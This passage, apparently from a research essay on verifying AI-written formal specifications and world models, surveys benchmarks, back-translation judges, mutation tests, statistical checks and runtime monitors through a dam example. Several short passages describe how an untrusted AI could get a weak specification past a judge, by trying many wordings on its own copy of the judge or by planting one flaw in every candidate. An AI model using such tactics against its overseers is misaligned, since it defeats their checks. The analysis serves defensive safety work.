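If p is 5%, this chance is 5% for one plan, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Real attempts are often variations on one plan and are affected by the same model errors, so the chance usually grows more slowly. Still, a plan that passed on the fiftieth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first, and the operator needs a record of the failures to tell them apart. The operator should also test the model on the conditions that the chosen plan relies on. For the dam, the operator should find out why the bound for those ten days is 5 when it is 7 for the rest of the season.

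### How common the faults are

The most direct count of faulty specifications comes from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They coined "vericoding" for the task of writing a program and its proof from a formal specification, and collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. AI had translated many of these between languages. For each language and source of tasks, they read five randomly chosen successful outputs. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The sample was at most about 125 outputs, so the true rates could easily be several points higher or lower. The faults also varied by language. For example, weak specifications from bad translation were common in Verus.

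These rates apply only to tasks that the AI had solved, and selection affects them too. An AI can nearly always satisfy a weak specification, but it often fails on a faithful one. If w is the share of weak specifications, all of which the AI satisfies, and s is its success rate on the faithful ones, then the share of weak specifications among its successes is

w / (w + (1 − w)s).

The table shows this for w = 5%.

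| Success rate on faithful specifications | Weak specifications among all successes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 20% | 21% |

So the rate of weak specifications in the whole benchmark was probably below 9%. But someone who uses only programs with a proof will face the higher rate, which rises as the proofs get harder. Together, the models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Better provers would shrink this selection effect but would not fix the weak specifications.

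In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another group's method, in which an AI writes a Dafny program that a tool then converts to Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming problems, ten times each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part that specifies what the output must be. For these programs, the verifier had checked other properties, such as that the program always finishes. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that used a definition from a separate specification.

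Most of the programs worked, so this is not a failure rate of 98%. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a postcondition can be meaningful without such a definition, and 1,519 of the 1,640 programs passed the ordinary tests. Those tests, rather than the proofs, are the reason to believe that the programs worked. Only 1,270 passed a stricter set of tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 verified programs did not.

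The same group's method requires each verified part of a program to have at least one postcondition that uses a definition from the specification. Still, 124 of 1,080 verified programs (11%) failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 (15%) failed on another. The cause could be a wrong specification, but it could also be an error in the tests or in the conversion to another language.

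Of the 1,316 programs that passed their proofs and tests on the second set, only 535 also met a stricter standard, which included checking that the specification accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones. Most of the other 781 presumably failed because their specifications were too weak, since the programs themselves had already passed. These weak specifications have done no harm yet, but they would start to matter if someone trained an AI against them, as the thesis did, or let it search for the simplest program that passes.

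All these figures come from short programs. Bursuc and colleagues report that a typical solution in their benchmark is under 100 lines. Each task came from an existing problem, documentation page or verified program, which a reader could compare with the specification. A model of a river basin would be far longer and would have no original to check it against, so its error rate is unlikely to be lower.

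## Checking a formal specification against what was asked for

A verifier does not take the English requirement as input, which is why the Dafny verifier accepted all 182 of the mismatched pairs that Amster and colleagues used. Someone has to compare the requirement with the formal specification in another way, and no algorithm can settle whether they match, because the requirement is in English.

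We can think of each document as a list of the input-output pairs it allows. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call a specification faithful if it allows exactly the pairs that the requirement allows. If it allows extra outputs, a wrong program can pass the verifier. If it allows too few, a right program can fail, which wastes work but does no harm. With assumptions about inputs, the danger is the other way round, as when the dam's inflow bound excludes a wet week. (Researchers call these properties soundness and completeness, but Lahiri and Agarwal and colleagues use the two words in opposite senses.)

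### Translating the specification back into English

Claimcheck, a tool by Amster and colleagues, checks a specification against its requirement using two AI models instead of showing both texts to one. A translator reads the specification but not the requirement, and describes in plain English what the specification guarantees. A judge then reads this description and the requirement, but not the specification, and decides whether they express the same guarantee. Amster and colleagues keep the requirement from the translator because they think a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to be about sorting.

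For the faulty specification that removes the last element of a list instead of the first, the translator wrote that the result contains every element except the last. The judge compared this with the request to remove the front element and reported the mismatch. The error is hard to see in the code but obvious when both descriptions are in English.

To test the tool, Amster and colleagues collected 3,234 rows, each with a requirement, a formal text and a label marking the pair as faithful or not. The formal texts are 362 Dafny specifications of textbook programs and 2,872 statements of university competition problems in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The researchers made the unfaithful rows by damaging one side of a correct pair, for example by negating a theorem or changing a number. They also included 1,029 harmless rewrites, nearly a third of the rows, so that a judge could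 not do well just by approving everything that looks unedited. These rewrites change the text but not the meaning, for example by adding a double negation. For Dafny and Lean, a prover confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rewriting rules that are valid for every statement.

They score a judge by macro recall, the average of the share of faithful rows it accepts and the share of unfaithful rows it rejects. A judge that approves everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its macro recall is 50%, however few unfaithful rows there are. On Dafny, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the faithful rows and rejected 94.5% of the unfaithful ones, for a macro recall of 93.1%.

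| Macro recall | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The two-step method gains 8.2 to 9.8 points over a single plain question. Part of the gain comes from the judge's instructions, which include the list in the table's middle row. A single model given the same list gains 3 to 5 points, and the other 4.2 to 6.0 seem to come from splitting the work. A further experiment supports this. When the translator could also read the requirement, the share of unfaithful rows the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, presumably because the translator described what it expected to find.

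Macro recall treats accepting an unfaithful statement and rejecting a faithful one as equally bad, which is wrong for a safety specification. Most of claimcheck's gain came from accepting more of the faithful statements. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the 665 unfaithful statements and the single model with the list caught 95.9%, so claimcheck let through about 77 and the single model about 27. Someone who mainly wants to keep unfaithful specifications out would do better with the single model here, although it rejects about 30% of the faithful ones.

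The gain also depends on the judge. The scores in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Amster and colleagues also tried other judges, in a version where the judge reads both the specification and the translation. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over its single answer, but Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, gained only 0.6 to 3.9. With the list, Gemini's single answer scored within a point of the two-step method in every language, and higher than claimcheck with Sonnet. A better judge therefore helped more than a better procedure, and the case for back-translation may weaken as models improve. The test may also be too easy to separate good judges. In Isabelle, 92% of the unfaithful rows are negations of the correct theorem, which Amster and colleagues consider the easiest defect to catch.

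### A comparison that back-translation lost

An earlier study, *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), favoured the direct question. It compared three automatic checks against human labels, on Lean statements that AI models had written for problems from China's university entrance exam. Precision is the share of approved statements that are faithful, and recall is the share of faithful statements that the check approves. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

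| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads both texts | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer, their own method | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Back-translation lost clearly on F1. But for a safety specification, precision matters more. Among the statements that the direct judge approved, 27% were wrong, compared with 7% for back-translation. These figures imply that the direct judge let through about ten times as many bad statements from the same set. (This takes "faithful" as the positive verdict, as most of the paper does, though one sentence in it fits the opposite reading.)

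The two studies also found different errors in back-translation. In Yu and colleagues' study it rejected half of the good statements, while in Amster and colleagues' study it accepted more good statements than the direct judge did. The judges' instructions may explain some of this difference. The judge's instructions in an earlier version of claimcheck were to be strict and to flag a mismatch when in doubt, but in the current version they are only to decide whether the two texts express the same guarantee. If the instructions do matter, users can set how strict the check is, and for a dam they should probably use the stricter wording.

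LeanScorer splits a problem into its premises and conclusions, has a model rate the translation of each, and gives a score of zero if any of them is seriously wrong. It did best in this comparison, but it sometimes approved theorems whose final claim was simply "True", which any prover can prove. It did so because the right conditions and conclusions appeared elsewhere in the text.

Yu and colleagues had also trained their translation model, partly by rewarding statements that a judge approved and partly by favoring statements that a prover could prove. Their prover eventually solved 18.0% of the exam problems when this model wrote the formal statements, but only 13.7% when human experts wrote them. They suggest that the prover was less used to the experts' more careful style, and that some faulty statements had got past LeanScorer. In any case, training on provability rewards a model for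 easy statements as well as for faithful ones.

### Specifications that require nothing

Vacuity checks need only the formal text. Besides searching for an example that satisfies all the assumptions, a tool can test whether each part of a property affects whether it holds. Suppose the dam's specification adds that whenever the water passes 95, the AI opens the spillway within a day. In the model the water never rises above 90, so this property holds even if the AI never opens the spillway. A tool can detect this by replacing "the AI opens the spillway" with a false statement and checking that the proof still succeeds.

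*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tests for weak specifications by rebuilding the program. GPT-4 writes new code from a Dafny specification, in which a neutral name replaces the program's own so that the model can't guess its purpose. If the new code and the original give different outputs on sample inputs, the specification is probably incomplete. This is one of six checks that compare the code, the specification and the English description with each other. Together, the checks accepted 87% of the correct textbook programs and rejected all of the deliberately incorrect ones. One of the six, in which GPT-4 compares a back-translation with the original description, was much weaker alone. According to Amster and colleagues, a single attempt rejected only 40% to 70% of each class of incorrect program.

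Rebuilding works only if the specification should determine one right answer for each input, as Sun and colleagues assume. Safety specifications usually leave many answers open. "Below 100 on every day" rightly allows many release plans, so a rebuilt plan would differ from the original even if the specification had no fault. Vacuity checks in general catch specifications that require nothing but miss those that require the wrong thing. A specification that set the dam's limit at 105 instead of 100 would pass all of these checks.

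### Damaged examples and executable tests

Mutation testing checks whether a specification rejects damaged versions of something correct. In the version Lahiri describes, the tester starts with inputs and their correct outputs, all of which the specification should accept. The tester then alters each output and counts how many altered pairs the specification rejects. The test doesn't need a program, so the tester can run it before anyone writes one. For the dam, the tester could take a ten-day record in which the water stayed below 100 and change day 6 to 105. A specification that checks only day 10 would accept the altered record, which exposes the fault.

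A tester can damage code in the same way and count how many buggy versions the specification rejects. Damaging the specification can also be useful. If the proof about the dam still went through after someone raised the inflow bound from 5 to 50, the proof would not need the original bound. The weak point of these tests is choosing what to alter. Lahiri notes that the altered outputs should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. Some alterations also aren't errors. Changing a level from 90 to 93 leaves the record acceptable, so someone has to know which altered records are wrong.

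Agarwal and colleagues took their damaged examples from "hacks" on Codeforces, a programming contest site. Hacks are inputs that competitors submit to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. The team turned 581 contest problems into tasks in which an AI agent reads the problem and writes a specification in Verus. Verus specifications don't normally run, so the team extended a tool that compiles them into ordinary code. They then tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs, with an average of about 230 cases per problem.

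Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Codex would have scored 77% if the tests had included only cases that a specification should accept. In one problem, the numbers in each pair had to have no common factor other than 1, but the specification required only that they not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. Codex could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly, writing correct Python code for 153 of 187 such problems.

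Codex then judged its own specifications by reading them. It approved 49 of the 191 that had failed a test (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed them all. This gives a macro recall of about 83, close to the single-model scores on claimcheck's rows. Its approval was still informative, because 36% of all the specifications had failed a test but only 14% of the ones it approved had. The tests can't find every fault, so the true error rates could be higher, and some of the 26 rejections may have been correct.

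These tests depend on correct answers from a contest site. There is no comparable set of answers for a river, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that even a large set of tests can't rule out every error.

### Proof of equivalence to a trusted reference

If a trustworthy person has already written a formal version of the requirement, a prover can do the whole comparison by trying to prove that the specification and that version imply each other. A proof in both directions shows that the two are equivalent, but a failed attempt doesn't show that they differ, because the prover may have missed a proof. *ProofBridge* (2025) uses this method for theorems in Lean, and Sun and colleagues use it for Dafny specifications. *ProofBridge* describes directly measuring whether a Lean theorem matches an English one as an unsolved challenge.

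Even a successful equivalence check can mislead if both specifications contradict themselves, because any two specifications that allow no outputs are equivalent, however different their purposes. When Amster and colleagues built their harmless rewrites, they therefore discarded any whose conditions on the output Dafny could prove false.

The method can't help with a new specification, because there is no earlier one to compare it with. It is more useful for revisions. Suppose hydrologists have read and approved a specification for the dam, and the AI proposes a tidier version. If a prover shows that the new version implies the old one, any plan that meets the new version also meets the approved one, so the hydrologists only need to read any new assumptions.

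### Round trips through a solver

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a way to produce two formal versions of a rule and compare them, without a trusted reference. A model translates an English rule into logic. A fresh call to the model translates the logic back into English, and another translates that English back into logic. The solver Z3 then searches for a situation in which the two formal versions give different answers. If none exists, the versions are equivalent. If they differ, a model reads all four texts and identifies the earliest step that went wrong. The system redoes that step and everything after it, up to three times.

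The researchers tested this on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules. Before repair, the two formal versions agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, repair raised agreement to about 85% for both sets. One of the researchers then read 25 of the formal rules without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 1 had a small error, compared with 3 of the 11 that had failed. None of the 25 had a serious error. A pass is therefore mild evidence of faithfulness, and most of the failures in this small sample were false alarms.

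The solver compares the two formal versions with each other, not with the original rule. Suppose the requirement is that the dam's water stay below 100 on every day, but the first translation covers only day 10. The English translated back from it will then mention only day 10, and so will the second formal version. The solver will correctly report that the two are equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A clearly stated wrong rule passes easily, so a pass is probably informative only because rules that are hard to translate tend to cause errors at every step.

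Repair can hide the problem further. When two versions disagreed, Claude attributed the mismatch to the last translation more than half the time, and redoing that step can produce agreement without changing the version that people will use. Claimcheck avoids these problems because its judge compares the back-translation with the original requirement, but it depends on the judge's reading instead of a proof. Amrollahi and colleagues warn against using their system's output in safety-critical applications without independent review by a qualified expert.

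### Asking the user about a single case

When two formal specifications differ, a solver can produce a case that one allows and the other forbids, and a person can judge that case without reading any logic. Suppose an AI offers two specifications for the dam, one that checks every day and one that checks only day 10. A record with water at 105 on day 6 and 90 on day 10 violates only the first. An engineer who sees this record will say it is unacceptable, which rules out the specification that checks only day 10.

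Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that uses this idea for programs. It writes several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. If the user asked for the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A "no" settles how to treat repeated elements. In a study, 15 professional developers judged the AI's code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.

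Agarwal and colleagues give some evidence of how often this could help with specifications. They ran Codex three times on each of their 581 problems. At least one attempt produced a specification that passed every test on 439 problems, but all three did on only 202. On the other 237, only some attempts passed, so a well-chosen case could have shown the user which to keep. On the remaining 142 problems no attempt passed, and the user could at most have rejected all three.

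If all the candidates share a mistake, no case will reveal it. The user must also know the right answer for each case, which is easy for a list of three numbers but may be hard for a river basin. And if an untrusted AI writes all the candidates, it can hide a flaw by putting it in all of them. It would be harder to hide the flaw from a rival AI that searches for cases that reveal it.

### Long documents, unfinished requirements and world models

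These results come from short texts. Amster and colleagues tested single program specifications and single theorem statements, and Agarwal and colleagues tested contest problems that fit in one file. A world model could have thousands of statements. Suppose it has 1,000, of which 50 are wrong, and claimcheck performs as well as it did on Dafny. It would miss about 3 of the wrong statements and raise about 79 false alarms among the other 950. People could work through that many, but checking statements one at a time could still miss errors that arise between them. One part of the dam's model might measure inflow per day and another per hour, even though each matches its own English sentence. Amrollahi and colleagues translated each legal rule separately, and note that a rule may depend on definitions elsewhere in the law or suspend an obligation in another section.

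*FormaTheoria* (2026) applies such checks to a large project that translates published mathematics into Lean, working toward the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The system accepts a translated statement only if it passes Lean's checks, leaves existing theorems and definitions unchanged, and matches the source according to a separate AI reviewer with a checklist of common translation errors. This guards against a mistranslated definition that later theorems would rely on. However, the reviewer has a precise source to compare with, and no comparable text exists for a river basin.

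None of the test sets contains a specification that someone wrote to get past the checker. The unfaithful rows in claimcheck's test came mostly from mechanical edits, and the faulty Verus specifications came from models trying to pass the tests. An AI trying to get a weak specification accepted could test many wordings on its own copy of the judge. If the judge misses 5.5% of the unfaithful ones, as claimcheck did on Dafny, and its errors are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one of ten attempts will get through.

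All of these methods also take the requirement as given. Sun and colleagues weakened the English description and the specification together in 60 examples. The two texts then often agree, and Amster and colleagues left these examples out because no rule could label them reliably. Even a specification that matches the requirement perfectly will omit whatever the requirement omits, such as the town below the dam, and none of these checks will detect the omission.

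Much of a world model consists of claims about the world that don't come from any requirement. For example, the assumption that at most 5 units flow in each day is a claim about the river. A translator would turn it into a sentence such as "no more than 5 units flow in on any day", and a judge would confirm that this matches the hydrologists' report. The two texts would match even if the river brought 7 units in a day, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

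## Testing a world model against data

Someone has to measure a river to find out whether it ever brings more than 5 units of water a day. An AI can write a long and plausible model of the river in minutes, so most of the work is now testing the model. The tests also have to work if the AI has already seen the records people would test it against.

### World models written as code

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggested that large language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which draw random numbers wherever an outcome is uncertain. For the dam, such a program might draw ten days of rainfall at random, calculate the run-off and add it to the reservoir. Running it 10,000 times would give 10,000 possible ten-day periods. According to the paper, people should be able to read these programs, and predictive accuracy is one of the main difficulties.

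*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, compares models written as programs with neural networks that learn an environment and with language models prompted to predict each step. It rates programs as the easiest to verify and reuse, but each environment needs its own program.

In some fields these programs now predict very well. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes a system that searches for higher-scoring versions of a program. Fourteen of its models forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations better than the combined forecast of the CDC, the US public health agency. A single request to a language model is less reliable. *RefineStat* (2025) reports that models asked directly for statistical programs often write flawed ones, and that one kind of error makes the program overstate its uncertainty.

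The closest case to the dam is Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*. Xia started from a simple model of how rain becomes streamflow and had AI agents help to refine it, under his instructions and within physical laws that he had fixed beforehand. The result has 35 parameters for each river and no neural network inside. The usual score for such models is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency,

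NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean flow).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0.

| Median NSE in years kept for testing | 602 British rivers | 593 US rivers | 505 Australian rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia's model | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| Better of two neural networks | 0.869 | 0.754 | 0.762 |

Groups of three neural networks still did slightly better than a group of Xia's models, by 0.003 to 0.012. But hydrologists can read Xia's models, and their nearly equal performance removes one reason for accepting a black box.

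### What a good score leaves out

Xia fitted the parameters to the years 1989 to 2008, chose between versions on 2009 and 2010, and tested on 2011 to 2019. Testing on years not used to build the model is the standard check that it has not just memorised its data. He also developed the model without the Australian rivers, which makes the result for those rivers more convincing.

A score of 0.863 means the typical error is about 37% of the river's usual variation, since the square root of 1 − 0.863 is 0.37. That is excellent for forecasting, but a safety proof needs a limit on the error on the worst day, which can't be derived from an average.

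A model with the wrong physics can also score well. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple models to the same streamflow record. One conserved water and scored 0.97. The other lost 15% of its water to a sink that was left out of its output, but still scored 0.93, well above the 0.75 that a common guideline rates as very good. Other parts of the model presumably made up for the missing water, and might not do so in a different climate.

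So the same researchers wrote 37 tests that need no river records. Each test generates artificial weather and checks a consequence of a physical law. For example, warmer air with the same rainfall must reduce run-off, and a storm can't change the flow on earlier days. To check the tests, the researchers ran them on 18 models that follow the physics exactly and 59 that they had broken on purpose. Of the 28 models to which at least five tests applied, only three passed everything, and those were exact models built as references. Conventional models passed 76% of their tests and AI-based ones 74%. Nearly half of all model-test pairs gave no result because the model did not output the quantity being tested. Anyone who commissions a world model should therefore require it to output where all the water is.

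An average can also hide an error that an AI will seek out. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had GPT-5.4 models write the rules of board games as Python code, which a search program then used to choose its moves. He accepted the code once it predicted every move in a sample of random games. For tic-tac-toe, he also checked an accepted program on all 5,478 positions that can arise and found no relevant error, which is as good as a proof because the check covered every case.

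He then added a rule to a small chess-like game: if the game reaches 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. He gave the AI the other rules but not this one. If r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, the chance that n games all miss it is (1 − r)^n, or about 36% when r is 2.5% and n is 40. The code passed the test in nine of 20 attempts, always because no sampled game had triggered the missing rule. Those nine programs won 34.5% of their games against an opponent with the correct rules, compared with 49.9% in an even match. More examples of play did not teach the AI the missing rule, so the fix was for a person to add it.

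Such a rule was hard to find. Aguilar Martín tried six others in two games, and each either mattered little or came up fairly often in random play, so the problem may be uncommon in small games. He designed another game to make the test miss a fault. A faulty program got through 2,000 random games without a mismatch but lost every real game. When he replaced one of the 2,000 with a game by a trusted player, the test detected the fault. For the dam, this means testing the model on the water levels and release plans that a capable controller would choose, as well as on ordinary days.

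### Comparing simulated and observed statistics

A thousand simulated years of inflow should resemble the real years in their averages, their extremes and the length of their wet spells, even though nobody expects the model to predict the exact inflow on a given day next year. The tester's choice of which of these to compare matters a great deal.

Suppose the river brings 7 units on one day in ten and 3 on the other days, and the AI releases 4 a day. The water rises by 3 on a wet day and falls by 1 on a dry one, so it can't get from 80 to 100 within ten days unless at least seven of them are wet. If wet days occur independently, the chance of seven or more is less than one in 100,000. If they come in ten-day spells, it is one in ten. When the real wet days come in spells, a model that treats them as independent can match the river's daily average and spread exactly but underestimate the risk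 by a factor of more than 10,000. Comparing the model's ten-day totals with the river's would reveal the error, which is why the tester should start with the quantities that the proof uses.

In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) scored models of a single nerve cell this way. The cell fires partly at random, so he compared six summary statistics, such as the number of spikes, instead of the voltage at each moment. For one simulated cell, the error was 0.38 for a model that included the randomness and 7.41 for a model that didn't.

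### Credence in published models

At Level 2 of the ladder for world models, an AI produces many candidate models with a probability for each, and people check whether the AI gives enough probability to models that scientists have published. The probabilities should follow from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that the model gave to the data.

Suppose the AI's own model of the river never allows more than 5 units a day, while the hydrologists' published model gives each day a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding that limit. If the river stays within the limit for 1,000 days, that record has a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 37%, under the published model and 100% under the AI's. If the two models started out equally probable, the published model should still have a probability of 27%. An AI that assigns it 0.01% must have started with odds of about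 3,700 to 1 against it, and people can ask why.

If the verifier averages the risk over all the models, the test limits how much the AI can understate the risk relative to a model people trust. If the published model has weight w and gives the plan a risk R, the total risk is at least w × R, whatever the AI's other models contain. With a weight of 10%, the total is at least a tenth of the risk the hydrologists would estimate. People can choose the minimum weight, so they control this limit.

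But the probabilities only rank the models on the list. In one of Murphy's runs, the best candidate after 14 experiments still predicted badly. The program then asked the language model for new models, and one of the three it added sharply reduced the error. Until then, all the probability had been divided among models that were missing something. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) also identifies the language model's ability to propose relevant models as a bottleneck. If neither the AI nor the scientists have thought of a cause of floods, the credence test can't reveal it.

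### How much a clean record supports

Suppose nobody has seen an excess inflow in n days. If the true chance is r a day and the days are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − r)^n. The largest r that still gives the record a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The upper limit on r with 95% confidence is about 3/n, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. For a confidence of 1 − δ, Aguilar Martín gives the general form ln(1/δ)/n.

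A record of 3,000 days, a little over eight years, therefore supports a limit of 0.001 a day, or about 1% for a ten-day plan. A limit of one in a million a day would require a record of 3 million days, or some 8,200 years. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a similar example, in which a self-driving car covers a million miles without human intervention, and concludes that the failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. The data support that conclusion with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is three in a million miles.

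The dam's operators could pool their data with data from other rivers. A thousand rivers with eight years of records each would supply about 3 million days. But one storm can flood many rivers at once, and the limit would apply to an average river, not to this one. The operators could also fit a curve to the largest flood of each year and extend it to rarer floods, as hydrologists do. The answer would then depend on the shape of the curve where there are no data.

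Excess days on a single river also cluster, which can make the risk of overfilling the reservoir much higher than the limit of 0.001 suggests. Suppose the inflow is 7 on excess days and 5 on all others, and the AI releases 4 a day. The water reaches 100 by day 10 if at least five of the ten days are excess days. If each day has an independent chance of 0.001 of being an excess day, the probability of five is less than one in a trillion. Now suppose that excess days come in ten-day floods, and that a flood has a 0.001 chance of starting each day. A flood that starts on any of the first six days will overfill the reservoir, so the risk is about 0.6%. An eight-year record with no excess days is equally likely under both assumptions.

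Slow changes in climate are worse. If the climate alternates between wet and dry decades, the whole record may come from a dry one, and then it counts as only one trial. From one trial without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure is below 95%. If the climate is changing, a longer record doesn't fix the problem, because the older data come from a time when the river behaved differently.

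### Why records of the past leave questions open

Even a long record covers few of the conditions that a river can produce. Li and colleagues consider six quantities, such as rain, temperature and soil moisture, and divide each into ten ranges, which gives a million combinations. Forty years of daily data can cover at most 1.5% of them, and a model has to extrapolate to the rest. An AI that runs the dam better than people did will probably encounter some of the missing combinations, since it will make choices that people didn't.

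Those choices cause a second problem. Suppose past operators released only 4 units a day when the forecast was dry, and opened the gates wide when they expected rain. In the records, a release of 4 is nearly always followed by a safe level. A model that learned from the records without the forecasts would predict that releasing 4 is safe whatever the forecast. It would predict held-out years very accurately, because the same operators made the decisions in those years too. But the AI may release 4 even when rain is forecast, and the model's prediction could then be wrong. Statisticians call the forecast a confounder, because it affected both the release and the water level.

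Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, generalize this to simulators of real systems. They call a simulator correct if, for every starting point and every sequence of actions, its possible futures have the same probabilities as those of the real system. They show that records of other people's decisions can't establish that a simulator is correct without strong assumptions, such as that there are no hidden confounders, but can prove that it is wrong.

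Their method builds on bounds by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose the operators released 4 units a day in 60% of the recorded periods, and the level stayed below 90 in 95% of those periods. If they had released that amount in every period, the level would have stayed below 90 in at least 57% of all periods (0.6 × 0.95) and at most 97%, which adds the other 40% on the assumption that the level would have stayed below 90 in all of them. A model that predicts 99% is therefore wrong, whatever the operators knew. The data don't rule out a model that predicts 90% or one that predicts 60%.

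Cornish and colleagues extended the bounds to sequences of decisions and used them to test a simulator of human physiology against records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Their method assumes that the recorded cases are independent, so clustered floods weaken it too. It also loses its power if the AI's plan is new. If the operators followed a particular ten-day plan in only 2% of periods, the bounds run from about 2% to nearly 100%, and almost any model passes the test.

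### Experiments that separate rival models

An experiment can distinguish in a day between models that fit years of passive records equally well. Suppose that in one model the dam's gates open at once, and in another they take three days. If the operators have released exactly 4 units every day, both models fit every day on record. Ordering a release of 10 units on a single day would distinguish them, because the first model predicts a lower water level the next day and the second predicts it three days later.

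Murphy's program automates this choice. A language model proposes candidate models, and ordinary numerical methods fit them to the data and weight them. The program then runs the experiment for which the leading candidates' predictions differ most. He tried it on simulated chemical reactions, virtual diabetes patients and simulated nerve cells. On the reactions, after 3 initial measurements and 22 more that it chose, it predicted new experiments better than the alternatives he tested with the same number of measurements.

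After 15 measurements, it recovered the exact form of the law in one case. In another, it multiplied the right law by three factors that have no effect in the true reaction, but its predictions were still within the required accuracy. In a third, it chose a formula in which the reaction rate levels off at high concentrations, although the true rate keeps rising. That formula failed the accuracy test, but it might have passed if the test had covered only low concentrations. Li and colleagues describe a similar danger for river models, whose predictions can level off above the largest flow in their data.

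All of Murphy's experiments took place in simulators, where mistakes do no harm. The dam's operators can test a model with a trial release but not with a flood. Someone other than the AI should also supply some of the rival models, because an AI that chooses all of them can leave out the one whose predictions differ from its own on the dangerous point.

### Proof from a more basic model

A proof can cover floods that nobody has seen if people already trust a more detailed model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the simple model a sound abstraction of the detailed one if it allows every step the detailed model can take, once the states before and after the step are translated into the simple model's terms.

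This condition catches the faulty rule that water always stays in its ten-unit band. From a level of 89, with 5 units coming in and 4 going out, a model that tracks the exact level moves to 90. This breaks the rule, so the proof fails and the prover can report 89 as the reason. The check needs no river data and covers every action and every state in the detailed model, including those missing from the records.

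In Xia's model of a real river, every internal flow leaves one store and enters another at the same rate, so the model can't leak, whatever its parameters are. This form rules out the leaky model from *HydroTuring*. But Xia also explains that simple models lose spatial detail. Two valleys that hold the same amount of water can respond differently to rain if their wet patches lie in different places. When a modeller averages the land into a few stores, the response to rain also depends on past weather, and the model needs extra variables to represent that dependence.

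The parameters still have to come from data, as Xia says. A proof can show that water doesn't vanish between the hills and the dam, but it can't show that no more than 5 units will arrive. Rainfall has physical limits, but they are probably far higher than the dam could handle. The approach therefore works best for modeling things that engineers built, such as gates and pumps, and least well for weather and people.

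### Monitoring and backup control

Some errors will get past every check made before the system starts, so a runtime monitor watches for failed predictions and hands control to a backup. Zou points out that after detecting a change, the system must also work out what it means for safety. For the dam, this means working out whether the backup still has time to act.

Suppose the gates take three days to open and can release 9 units a day once open. The AI releases 4 units a day and the true inflow is 7, so the water rises by 3 a day. The monitor raises the alarm after one day, when the level is 83. The level reaches 92 by the time the gates open, and then falls. If the monitor had waited until the level reached 95, the water would have risen to 104. The monitor therefore has to raise the alarm when the prediction fails, before the water is dangerously high.

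With an inflow of 12, the level is 88 after one day and the alarm sounds, but the water passes 100 on day 3, before the gates have opened. For a steady inflow of x, the level at the end of day 4 is 80 + 4(x − 4), so the backup works only if x is less than 9. Without a monitor, the plan works for a steady inflow below 6. Monitoring therefore weakens the assumption the plan needs, from an inflow below 6 to one below 9, but the backup still depends on a model of the river.

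The warning comes too late if the backup has no safe action left or if the harm happens in a single step. A monitor that reads the gauge once a day will miss a four-hour surge that causes damage downstream.

A sensitive monitor also raises false alarms. If it raises the alarm whenever the daily inflow falls outside the range that the model gives a 99% probability, it will do so about once in 100 days even if the model is perfect. Operators who get three or four false alarms a year may learn to ignore the monitor.

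### Whether every test can be evaded

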